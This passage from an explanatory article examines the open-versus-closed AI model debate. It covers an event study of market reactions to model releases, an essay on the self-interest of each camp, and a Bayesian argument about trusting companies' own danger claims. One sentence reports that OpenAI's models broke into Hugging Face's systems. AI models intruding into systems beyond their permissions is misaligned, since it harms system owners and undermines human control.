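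The study cannot show that the releases caused these movements, because other economic news might have coincided with one kind of release more than the other. The periods also overlap heavily. The 47 periods of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, about twice the number in the years he studied, so he had to assume that the effects of neighbouring releases simply add together.

Even if the releases did move yields, the reason is unclear. Investors might expect open models to speed up growth, lead more companies to borrow to install AI, or increase the risk of catastrophe, and any of these could raise yields. Their reaction would also not show that their expectations were correct.

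Share prices would be a more direct test of whether open models hurt the companies that sell closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the share-price results were not statistically significant. For Google and Amazon, the difference reversed slightly when Björkegren included 2025. He discloses that he is an advising fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, but readers can repeat the analysis with public data rather than rely on his impartiality.

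### Interests in every camp

Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, an essay published on 28 July 2026, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because these threaten their valuations. Nvidia gains from open models because they spread AI work among many customers too small to design their own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face proposed a $100 million settlement that Artzi thought looked like a gift to that platform.

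Academics have an interest too, and Artzi includes himself because his research depends on open models. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, says he is writing only as a Cornell professor, and deliberately leaves Google out of his survey. He is honest about this, but the omission leaves a large gap because Google sells closed models, gives away smaller open ones called Gemma, and had just signed the letter on open weights.

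Artzi still finds serious arguments on both sides. He accepts that a model's safeguards can fail, but sees a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. He complains that the quarrel over motives distracts people from harder questions, such as who will pay to train open models and how much the Chinese state supports the laboratories that release them. He adds that if those laboratories rely on distillation, the closed companies have been paying part of the cost of training open models.

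### When a motive matters

Artzi lists interests for almost everybody, but having an interest does not make someone's argument wrong. Amodei says that nobody can recall weights after their release. Anthropic profits when customers cannot download an equivalent model, but the statement is true whoever makes it, and anyone can check it. Similarly, LeCun argues that a few companies could bias what everyone learns, and people can examine his reasons without knowing who pays him.

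Motives matter more when the audience cannot check what a speaker says. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that an unreleased model is dangerous, and then its maker says that it is. If the maker would say this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent when it was false, the chance rises to 69 per cent. If the maker benefits from sounding alarmed, and would say it 60 per cent of the time even when it was false, the chance rises only to 27 per cent. The warning is still slight evidence of danger, so the maker's motive is no reason to conclude that the model is safe.

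Outside testing reduces the need to trust a company's claims about its own models. Amodei says tests before release should settle whether open models are more dangerous. When Epoch AI examined the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, readers no longer had only Anthropic's word for the model's hacking ability. This helps only if the testers are independent and have enough access to find results the company would dislike.

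Forecasts are harder to check. Amodei's expectation of very powerful AI soon helps Anthropic raise money, and LeCun's belief that language models will not get there helps AMI Labs, which is building an alternative. But LeCun was already saying in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, when Facebook hired him in 2013, that human-level machines were "far away", so he could not have formed that opinion because of AMI Labs. His consistency does not make the forecast right, and AI has improved enormously since he first made it.
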